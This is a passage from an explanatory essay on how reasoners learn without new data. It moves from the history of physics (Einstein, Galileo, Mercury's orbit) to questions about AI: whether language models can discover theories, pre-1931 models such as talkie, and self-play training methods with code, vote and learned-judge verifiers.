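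The logic is sound, and the farmer used it too, but critics doubt the likelihood ratio is anywhere near 4. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Nobody searching for Vulcan in 1860 considered curved spacetime as an alternative. The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in 2014 that accepting theories without experimental tests would damage science. Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, accepts that scientists use reasons like Dawid's to decide which ideas to pursue, but denies that these reasons can establish a theory. He also points out that many string theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a new family of particles, but it found none in its first decade.

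"Non-empirical" is also a misleading name for this kind of support, because Dawid's arguments use observations, though not of the things that string theory is about. They rely on physicists' failure to find a rival theory, which is a contingent fact about physicists, and on the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a collider.

### The expanding universe

General relativity provides a case in which reasoning reached a surprising possibility years before anyone had the data to confirm it. For a universe with matter spread evenly through it, and negligible pressure, the theory gives

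a″ / a = −(4πG/3)ρ + Λc²/3

Here a is the scale of distances between galaxies, a″ is its acceleration, ρ is the density of matter, G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. Einstein's original equations had no Λ term, so the right-hand side was negative in any universe that contained matter. Distances therefore could not stay the same. Gravity would slow an expansion or speed up a collapse.

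Einstein, like most astronomers at the time, believed that the universe was static. In 1917 he added Λ, the *cosmological constant*, to his equations and chose its value so that its repulsion exactly balanced the gravity of matter. Alexander Friedmann in 1922 and Georges Lemaître in 1927 showed that the equations also allow an expanding universe. In 1930 Arthur Eddington pointed out that Einstein's static universe was unstable. If it grew even slightly, the density of matter would fall while Λ stayed the same, and the universe would keep growing. Einstein could have discovered this in 1917 without any new data.

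But the equations didn't determine whether the universe was expanding or contracting, or how fast. Edwin Hubble settled the matter in 1929 by comparing the distances of 24 galaxies with their redshifts. A *redshift* is a stretching of light towards longer wavelengths, which occurs when a galaxy is moving away. Vesto Slipher had measured most of the redshifts, and Hubble had estimated the distances, partly from stars that vary in brightness. The more distant galaxies were moving away faster, roughly in proportion to their distance, as they would in a uniform expansion. Einstein gave up the cosmological constant in 1931.

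Duhem's problem arose here too. Fritz Zwicky suggested in 1929 that light might lose energy on its way to us. That would explain the redshifts without expansion, but it would not make distant events seem to happen more slowly. In an expanding universe, a supernova whose light has doubled in wavelength should appear to take twice as long to fade. Astronomers observed such slowing in the 1990s.

Hubble found an expansion rate about seven times the current estimate, which implied that the universe was around two billion years old, less than half the age of the Earth. A large part of the error came from his assumption that two kinds of variable star were the same. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, and cosmologists brought back the constant that Einstein had abandoned and set its value from measurements.

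### Proteins designed by a language model

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 models could design proteins. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and their order helps determine the shape it folds into. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the company asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to a chosen place on a target. The model worked out their shapes by reasoning and writing code, without using specialized biology models to generate them.

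The laboratory partner, Onava, then tested 322 candidates against five targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of them bound, or about 11%. Eighteen of those bound to IL-17A, an immune signal, and only one bound to TrkA.

The models had learned enough in training to produce a list on which about one protein in nine worked, but not enough to tell which ones. Before the tests, a person who knew only the overall success rate and picked a candidate at random would have had an 11% chance of getting one that bound. After the tests, she could pick one of the 35 that did. Good's theorem leaves out the cost of making and testing 322 proteins, which better reasoning can lower by putting fewer failures on the list.

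Duhem's argument applies to successes as well as failures. A specialized model called SolubleMPNN proposed the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make, so the 11% measures the whole process. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed new sequences for small proteins already known to bind. The results ranged from 75 of 88 for one target to 8 of 59 for another.

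UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models of partly reproducing their training data rather than having learned how proteins work. A remembered design would bind as well as a new one, so binding alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Infobae describes a more informative test, in which GPT-6.2 wrote sequences for three new shapes. Of 107 proteins, 14 bound. For one of the shapes, two of the model's sequences showed signs of binding even though they differed at 44 positions, which is harder to explain by memory.

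## How much can be learned by thinking about old observations

GPT-6.2 proposed its proteins before anyone had made them, using only what it had learned in training. At that stage it was a cut-off reasoner, meaning one that has past data but receives no new data. Such a reasoner may still be able to learn a lot from its old data, because that data may be relevant to questions it has not yet considered.

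### Learning by thinking

*Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo's 2024 review of research in psychology and AI, describes four ways of learning without new input.

People learn by explaining things to themselves. Most people overestimate how well they understand a zip until they try to explain how it works. People also learn by simulation. If three gears interlock in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out that the right one does too by picturing the gears moving. People also learn by analogy. Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals and inferred that accidental variation might arise in the wild as it does on farms.

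The fourth way to learn from old observations is to reason from them. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though few people see this at once. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah, including Harris. Since Harris loves someone, everyone loves Harris, including Trump.

In all four cases the learner has only what was already in her mind. Lombrozo still counts this as learning because a mental process can use information in some forms but not in others. For example, XLIII and XLVII are much easier to multiply once they are rewritten as 43 and 47. Thinking can also turn information implicit in a habit into an explicit belief. A child checks inside her shoe before putting it on because her parents do. When someone asks her why, she guesses that she is looking for spiders. If that is why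 people around her check their shoes, she has learned something new, although the information came from other people's experience with spiders.

None of this guarantees true conclusions. In one study, people judged a set of arguments without being told that some were their own from earlier in the session, and rejected only about two-thirds of their own invalid ones. Lombrozo expects such thinking to be somewhat reliable because evolution, experience or design has fitted it to the world. That makes it depend on past observation in a less obvious way. We get the right answer about the gears because our imagined gears behave like solid objects. A mind that imagined gears able to pass through each other might get a different answer.

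Bounded reasoners can't draw every conclusion in advance or know which ones they will need, so they draw them as needed. Language models do this too. In one of Lombrozo's examples, GPT-4 answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then multiplied 700 by 0.6 and corrected itself. She also cites evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps most when a model has seen related facts in small overlapping groups. Reasoning in steps then lets the model link two facts that never appeared together in its training data, much as the astronomer might connect entries from notebooks she filled years apart.

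### Galileo's falling stones

Some thought experiments seem to go further and establish a law of nature. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo attacked Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster:

1. Suppose that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four.
2. Tie them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than eight.
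3. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should fall faster than eight.
4. This is a contradiction, so heavier stones do not fall faster, and all stones fall at the same speed.

The philosopher James Robert Brown thinks Galileo discovered a law of nature by reason alone. Galileo used no new data, and his conclusion is not a truth of logic. On Brown's view, laws are relations between abstract properties, and the mind can sometimes perceive these relations, much as some mathematicians think they perceive facts about numbers. If he is right, a reasoner can learn how this world works just by thinking.

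John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, replies that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with picturesque details. It can establish only what its premises support, and the premises come from experience or are simply assumed. He challenges his opponents to find a thought experiment that nobody can rewrite as an argument. He also points out that some thought experiments support opposite conclusions, which is easy to explain if one of the arguments has a false premise. Brown has to say instead that people sometimes misperceive laws, and he can't explain these mistakes as well as we can explain mistakes of eyesight.

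Galileo's second step shows why Norton's account is better. It assumes that two bodies joined together fall at a speed between their separate speeds. This is false of paper coffee filters falling through air. Two nested filters fall about 1.4 times as fast as one alone, because they have twice the weight but meet almost the same air resistance at any given speed. So logic doesn't guarantee the assumption, even if it holds for stones in a vacuum.

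The last step is also too general. Suppose that gold always fell at a speed of ten and wood at a speed of nine, whatever their weight. A gold ball tied to an equally heavy wooden one could then fall at nine and a half without contradiction. Galileo's argument counts against the idea that speed depends on weight, but not against the idea that it depends on the material. Physicists had to test that by experiment. Newton used pendulums to show that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later improved this to about one part in a billion.

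Galileo's readers could still learn that two of their beliefs conflicted. Lombrozo describes a recent study in which thought experiments brought out inconsistent intuitions about force and motion in the same people. Afterwards, they were less likely to accept the mistaken "impetus" theory that a moving object carries a force that keeps it going.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a reasoner cut off from new data could learn. His short story *That Alien Message*, available on Read the Sequences, is set on an Earth where people as clever as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about a month and a half they have sent a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and they then stop for ten years. Scientists spend those years studying the grid and arrive at two main theories, that it shows objects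 in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

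He accepts that a given number of bits limits how much anyone can learn from them, but thinks the limit is far above what people achieve. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about seven million bits, while a program for a theory of physics might need only thousands. If every bit were relevant, a few frames would be more than enough to identify one theory.

The superintelligence needs the third frame to see that the apple's speed is changing, because two frames show only how far it moved. Any three positions are consistent with constant acceleration, so it would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

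titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that the frames would not lead to Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but a video of two falling apples shows them speeding up in the same direction and not towards each other. To explain this by mutual attraction, the superintelligence would have to suppose that there is an object off screen about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

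The attraction between the apples is also far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force on each apple by its mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is more than ten times titotal's figure, apparently because titotal did not divide by the mass. In ten seconds each apple would move about 13 times the width of a hydrogen atom, rather than the one width titotal gives. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 1.2 days, not five.

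Even with these corrections, the webcam would not show the apples attracting each other. If one of its pixels covers a millimetre, each apple would move about a millionth of a pixel in ten seconds. Air would also push on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls, by titotal's estimate of the force of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built apparatus to isolate and measure such a weak attraction in the eighteenth century.

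Another difficulty is that the images of the apple and the grass in titotal's post are computer-generated, and the code that produced them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they are talking about different achievements. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a fairly high one, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering Einstein's theory.

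Coming up with general relativity mostly takes mathematics. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, decades before Einstein needed it. A mind that could search through all the simple theories of physics would probably come across general relativity, so Yudkowsky may well be right that it would consider the theory, and titotal goes too far in saying that it would have no reason to. But such a mind could have thought of the theory before it saw the apple fall, in which case the frames did little to bring the theory to mind.

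Even if the superintelligence thought of general relativity, the three frames would give it no reason to favour that theory over Newton's. At 30 frames per second, an apple falls only about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth, the predictions of the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the frames don't change the odds between them. If the superintelligence used Solomonoff's prior, and its shortest program for general relativity was 100 bits longer than its program for Newton's theory, it would consider general relativity about 10³⁰ times less probable both before and after watching the apple.

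Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory for a mind used to curved geometry. The odds between the two theories might then be about even, but they would also have been about even before the apple fell.

So titotal is right about belief, and Yudkowsky's claim is plausible only as a claim about which theories a superintelligence would think of. His broader point that people neglect what their data imply is still good. Einstein, for example, failed to notice that his static universe was unstable. But even the brilliant scientists in the story need more data. The second grid favours the five-dimensional theory over the cellular automaton, and the third requires a major change to their equations.

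### What old records did for general relativity

Old records can strongly support a new theory if they are better than three frames of an apple. In November 1915 Einstein used his new theory to calculate Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38). Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for decades. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) emphasises that Einstein got the right figure without adjusting anything to make it fit. This gave him strong new support for a contingent theory without any new observation.

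In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule is hard to apply to this case. Einstein was already practically certain of Mercury's orbit (E), so P(E) was about 1. If we treat E as certain, it is equally certain under his theory (H) and its rivals, so the rule gives P(H | E) = P(H), as if the orbit gave the theory no support. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

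Daniel Garber suggested that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that his theory implies the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had observed. Suppose he gave the theory a 20% chance before the calculation. If the theory was true, there was perhaps a 90% chance that the calculation would give about 43 arcseconds, and if it was false, perhaps a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio is 45, so his probability should have risen to about 92%. A reasoner who saw all the consequences of its beliefs would have counted this support as soon as it thought of the theory. Garber's suggestion may not be the whole answer, because Mercury's orbit still seems to support the theory today, even though nobody now learns anything from the calculation.

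The 2% figure depends on how Einstein found the theory. If he had tried one set of equations after another until he got 43, the match would have been much weaker evidence, like the one apparent success among 20 useless supplements. This is one reason Science 2.0 gives more weight to predictions of new results than to explanations of known ones.

A cut-off reasoner can partly get round this by hiding some of her records from herself. In Yudkowsky's story, groups of students see only the first 32 rows of a grid, form theories, and then check how well those theories predict the other 224. The astronomer could do the same with her notebooks, making predictions that could fail even though the data that will test them are years old. But she can test only predictions about things that someone recorded. Before 1919 nobody had measurements of starlight passing the sun that were good enough to test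 general relativity, so astronomers had to wait for an eclipse.

Old records can also give reason to expect something nobody has seen. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that researchers used fairly simple AI techniques to find patterns in data on particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. Physicists had taken decades to find the same patterns. In 1962, Murray Gell-Mann noticed a gap in one such pattern and predicted a particle that would fill it, the omega-minus. Experimenters found it with an accelerator in 1964. The old data gave him good reason to expect the particle, but the pattern might have broken down at that point, so an experiment was needed to confirm that the particle existed.

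### Whether language models can make the leap

Even with the right records, a reasoner has to think of the theory that explains them. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that large language models could not have done this for general relativity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, considers each kind of inference:

- Induction would not have been enough, because the data gave little reason to replace Newton's theory. Its predictions were almost perfect, and astronomers blamed the problem with Mercury on the imaginary planet Vulcan. A system that revises its theories only to reduce its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.
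- Deduction could have produced the equations from the right assumptions, and Zahavy thinks a language model might plausibly manage this. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations, but rejected them in the mistaken belief that they did not agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. It took Einstein two more years to recover. But deduction can't supply its own assumptions.
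- Abduction supplied them. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box that is accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this *equivalence principle* by imagining bodily sensations, which language models cannot do. He suggests that AI systems will need realistic simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

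Zahavy makes a good case that the data did not make general relativity inevitable. He is less convincing when he argues that a reasoner needs a body to discover it. He relies on Norton for the history, and the thought experiment about the box is easy to rewrite in Norton's way. All bodies fall equally fast under gravity, and all bodies released in an accelerating box approach the floor equally fast. So the physicist can't tell which situation he is in by dropping things, and perhaps he can't tell by any other means. That last step is a bold guess, but he could make it without having felt his own weight. titotal came close to the same idea by suggesting that the camera filming the apple might be on an accelerating spaceship.

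Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample to the need for a body. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at high frequencies. On Planck's proposal, a single unit at a very high frequency is more than the object's heat can usually supply, so such exchanges are rare and the total is finite. Nobody can feel this happening, and Planck reached the idea through mathematics.

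Balani and Panda say that the prediction of an infinity drove Planck to his proposal and that no data pointed to it. Historians usually say instead that Planck was trying to justify a formula he had just fitted to new measurements of infrared radiation, and that the infinity became a famous problem only later. His case is still good evidence that a theorist can make such a proposal without imagining any sensations, but not that he can do it without new data.

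*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes how particle physicists introduced a property called colour because the rules of quantum mechanics would otherwise have forbidden a known particle. They also introduced the charm quark so that certain unwanted processes would cancel out. Experiments confirmed both theoretical arguments years later.

Balani and Panda summarise two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory and treating gravity as the effect of a particle. The equations can therefore be reached without the thought experiment, although Feynman knew what he was aiming for and used physics that did not exist in 1915. Farmer suggests that some abduction is recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. Einstein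 may have done this with the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on.

Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that language models can't make the leap. They think a system abandons its basic assumptions only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, and a trained model with fixed weights faces none. As evidence, they cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the uncertainty in its output hardly changed. This suggests that the model often didn't detect its errors, but not that it couldn't form a new hypothesis. And believing a false theory doesn't make a physicist's brain use noticeably more energy.

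Zahavy accepts that the puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI require abduction, since the solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on a harder version in November 2026. So his argument now depends on the narrower claim that models can't invent new concepts of the kind Einstein needed.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that AI systems are missing something, but think this could change. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and give examples of AI systems making the first two kinds but not the third. They attribute this partly to what people have chosen to build. The most prominent systems were designed to make accurate predictions, such as of the weather or the shapes of proteins, and they do this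 very well without stating any law.

### Models that have read nothing recent

Asking an ordinary language model to discover general relativity can't show whether it could do so independently, because it has already read about the theory. Training a model only on old text avoids this problem. abvx's *Talkie* describes a test associated with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which researchers would train a model on nothing written after 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

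A cut-off of 1911 is too late to test Zahavy's claim, because Einstein published his first version of the equivalence principle in 1907. A model trained on that paper would already have the idea that Zahavy thinks language models can't reach, and would mainly have to find the right mathematics.

A developer named Hla (username mhla) has used earlier cut-offs. Hla trained a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on text from before 1900, then gave it the results of key experiments. A second model of the same kind has a cut-off of 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, it was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. That text covers Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon.

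A correct answer from a model like this would partly reflect the help it was given. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of experimental results and did not know which few would turn out to matter, so anyone who picks out the key ones for the model is using knowledge from after the cut-off. We would not learn much from a wrong answer either, since the models are tiny by current standards and might fail at any long piece of reasoning.

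When talkie came out in April 2026, it was the largest model of this kind. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford made it, and they trained a version for conversation on questions and answers drawn from reference works of the period (Willison 2026). Using period sources avoided teaching it modern ideas and manners.

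talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because by 1930 both of Einstein's theories of relativity and most of the basic ideas of quantum mechanics were in print. It can face questions about what came later, such as the helicopter, photocopying and much of nuclear physics. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* lists three kinds of test that its makers used. They measured how surprising it found later developments, tested it on programming, and compared it with a twin trained on modern text. Programming is a particularly clean test because there were no programming languages in 1930, so talkie could not have learned one from its books. The main danger is leakage. A single misdated book, or an old one with a modern preface, can reveal what the model is supposed to work out.

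The other solution is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known advances as puzzles without their field's technical terms, so that a model has to work out the solution rather than just recall it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a small experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025 had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing one. The model saw five episodes, 12 times each. Three were disguised episodes from the history of science, and two were invented. One of the historical episodes concerned how moving bodies behave, which the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained with an undetectable "aether" and Einstein explained without it.

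| Episode | Correct with real names | Correct when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Special relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

When the researchers also withheld the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data, the model scored 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. It still identified relativity every time, probably because the formula is famous enough to recognise even with different letters. Without that episode, it scored only about 35% on the disguised versions.

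The researchers conclude that on these five episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging the theories. That fits the historical episodes, but the made-up ones suggest a further explanation. The model presumably had not read about the made-up episodes, yet it got 83% right when the names were meaningful. Replacing the names removes clues about what the quantities are as well as where the story comes from, and a human physicist might also do worse without those clues. The experiment used one fairly small model from 2025, and the researchers do not claim that the result generalizes.

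If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have memorized the solution. The attempt at quantum gravity that used 400 million tokens was a test on such a problem. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked on it with GPT-6 Astra and posted an 83-page proposal in November. The proposal describes gravity in space without matter. He says it gives finite answers where calculations usually give infinite ones, and that it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Other physicists' reactions were mixed. Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt", and Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems introduced by the AI.

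Even if the mathematics is sound, the proposal would be only one of several hypotheses that fit the observations, as general relativity would be after three frames of the apple. It gives Einstein's equations at low energies, as any serious rival must, so the observations that support those equations can't favour it over its rivals.

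## AI systems trained on data they make themselves

An AI system that receives no new data can think about its old observations, and it can also train on its own output, so that what it works out changes how it answers later. The best-known early successes were programs that play board games.

### Learning a game from its rules

In 2017 the company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). This was *self-play*, in which a system learns from games or problems that it sets itself. As *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains, AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and played at random. It used a neural network that takes in a position, gives each move a probability and estimates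 who will win. Training repeats the same steps:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to explore. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

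A better network makes the next search better. Within 24 hours, AlphaZero was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it beat the strongest programs at the time in those games, respectively Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero's knowledge came from the rules and a great deal of computation. A simpler game shows how. Two players start with 21 counters and take turns to remove one, two or three, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who leaves four counters is sure to win, because whatever number her opponent takes, she can take the rest. For the same reason, a player who leaves eight can leave four on her next turn, and one who leaves twelve can leave eight. A program that played this game against itself would soon find that leaving four wins, and could then work backwards to the rule "always leave a multiple of four". It could learn this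 strategy without being told, because the strategy follows from the rules.

Which moves win at chess is also a logical fact, though a much harder one to work out. AlphaZero therefore learned logical facts it had not known, as a mathematician does.

Some people play the counter game so that whoever takes the last counter loses. The winning strategy is then to leave one more than a multiple of four. A program could master both versions by self-play, but it could not learn from self-play which version people play in a particular café. That is a contingent fact, and the program's games would go the same way whichever version the café's customers played. Self-play under one set of rules also teaches little about another. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

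### Language models that set their own problems

No rules determine the right answer to most questions people ask a language model. Researchers who wanted to apply self-play to language models therefore needed a source of problems and a way to score the answers. They mostly used *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both sets and solves problems about short computer programs. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds three, and chooses 5 as the input. A code interpreter runs the program to check that it works, and returns 13. This gives the model three kinds of problem, which the paper calls deduction (predicting the output from the program and the input), abduction (finding an input that produces 13) and induction (working out the program from several inputs and outputs). The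 interpreter then scores the model's answers. The model's reward for setting a problem is highest when it solves that problem rarely but not never.

R-Zero, also from 2025, uses two copies of a model and no interpreter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe how it works. A Questioner writes a problem and a Solver answers it several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Questioner's reward is

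r = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

If the Solver answers a problem eight times, the Questioner earns 1 when four answers agree and 0 when all eight do. The Questioner loses some of its reward for writing near-copies of the same problem. The Solver then trains on the problems of medium difficulty and earns a reward when it gives the most common answer.

Wang and colleagues ran both methods on two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These were *base models*, trained only to predict text. The table gives their average scores on seven mathematics tests.

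| Model | Before | After Absolute Zero | After R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 46.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% |

R-Zero's models practised mathematics, while Absolute Zero's practised programming and had to transfer what they learned to mathematics. R-Zero's larger gains therefore don't show that judging answers by vote works better than judging them with an interpreter.

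Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to extend self-play to requests with no single right answer, such as writing an email or planning a trip. A Proposer writes a request and a hint. A Generator answers once without the hint and once with it. The Proposer's reward is the average, over the tokens in the answer written without the hint, of

log P(token | request) − log P(token | request, hint)

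The Generator computes both probabilities. The reward is high if the hint makes the Generator much less likely to write what it wrote before. The Generator then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, so that it will eventually write such answers without one.

After two rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's average over seven measures of conversation, instruction-following and mathematics rose from 34.0% to 35.4%. The average for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, rose from 42.8% to 43.9%. R-Zero lowered both averages, though it made the Qwen model better at mathematics while making it worse at following instructions.

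Fewer than a tenth of the examples G-Zero used to train the Qwen model in the first round were mathematical, yet the model's score on a 2025 competition exam rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to reason more carefully from other kinds of task. However, the exam has only 30 questions, so the model went from about two correct answers to about four. Its score on the 2024 exam rose by less than one percentage point.

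G-Zero doesn't check whether the answer written with the hint is better, and a misleading hint can also change an answer a great deal. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method approaches the best possible performance, but the proof assumes that the hints usually help and that the requests cover a wide enough range. The Proposer also starts as a language model much like the Generator, so its hints can contain only information already in such a model.

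### What "zero data" means

Researchers describe all three methods as using "zero data", but this refers only to the extra stage of training. Before that stage, the models had learned English, arithmetic and Python from an enormous amount of human text, unlike AlphaZero or the networks trained from scratch on the output of random programs. Without that earlier training, the models could not have written problems for themselves.

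Human choices also enter during the extra stage. G-Zero's prompt lists the kinds of request that people make, and calls for mathematics or logic only about one time in six. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows a "self-improving" system to rely on outside components, such as checking programs and teacher models, as long as it runs without continuous human help. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that good data still has to be selected in self-play, but that the selection is done by whatever decides which answers to reward.

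Some systems also use a search engine. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that earlier methods often did poorly on open-ended factual questions because they lacked varied data and tools. It trains models that can search, using no questions written by people, and finds that they can match or beat models trained on human-written questions and answers. These models still get information from the outside world through the search engine.

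### What a verifier contributes

A *verifier* is anything used to judge an AI system's answers during training. The rules of chess, a code interpreter, a majority vote and another language model can all be verifiers, but they are prone to different errors.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question nine times, and each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority answer will be right about 73% of the time, so training on it will usually help. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority answer will be right about 27% of the time, and training on it will usually make the model more confident of the wrong answer. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it strengthens the ones a model makes consistently. Running a program, by contrast, would expose a wrong prediction of its output even if the model made that prediction all nine times.

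R-Zero makes this problem worse in one respect, because it rewards the Questioner most for problems on which only half of the Solver's answers agree. The most common answer is less reliable on these problems than on easy ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues note in their primer that labels chosen this way can become less accurate as the generated problems get harder.

A proof checker, like a code interpreter, works independently of the model's opinions, so a model cannot earn a reward for text that only sounds like a proof. But both tools can verify only logical facts, not empirical ones such as whether a program contains the right mass for the electron.

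Many tasks have no such checker, and researchers often train a second model to judge the answers instead. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a toy task in which a system had to find a short program that turned eight given inputs into the right outputs. The system generated many candidate programs, and a verifier picked one. One verifier ran the programs. The other was a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 scored examples to judge programs by their length and symbols.

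A randomly drawn program got about 8% of the outputs right. When the system chose the best of 2,048 candidates by running them, the score rose to 83%. When it chose by the learned judge's ratings instead, the score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% at 2,048, although the ratings kept rising. With more candidates, the system was more likely to find a bad program that the judge overrated.

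A better judge can delay this failure or make it milder. In a much larger version of the task, the score levelled off instead of collapsing. In tests with real language models as judges, the stronger judge held up significantly better than the weaker one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found a similar pattern. Systems that used formal checkers showed the strongest self-improvement, and those that relied on their own assessments the weakest.

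### Why a closed loop gains no information

In *closed-loop training*, a model trains on its own output with no independent check. Two papers from 2026 use the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about their source, to show that such a loop has a limit. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call what the model is meant to learn X, and the state of the model after t rounds Zₜ. The argument runs as follows:

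1. The model produces training data using only Zₜ and random choices that have nothing to do with X.
2. Training on these data produces the next state, Zₜ₊₁.
3. X can therefore influence Zₜ₊₁ only through Zₜ.
4. By the data processing inequality, I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ), so no round can increase the model's information about X.
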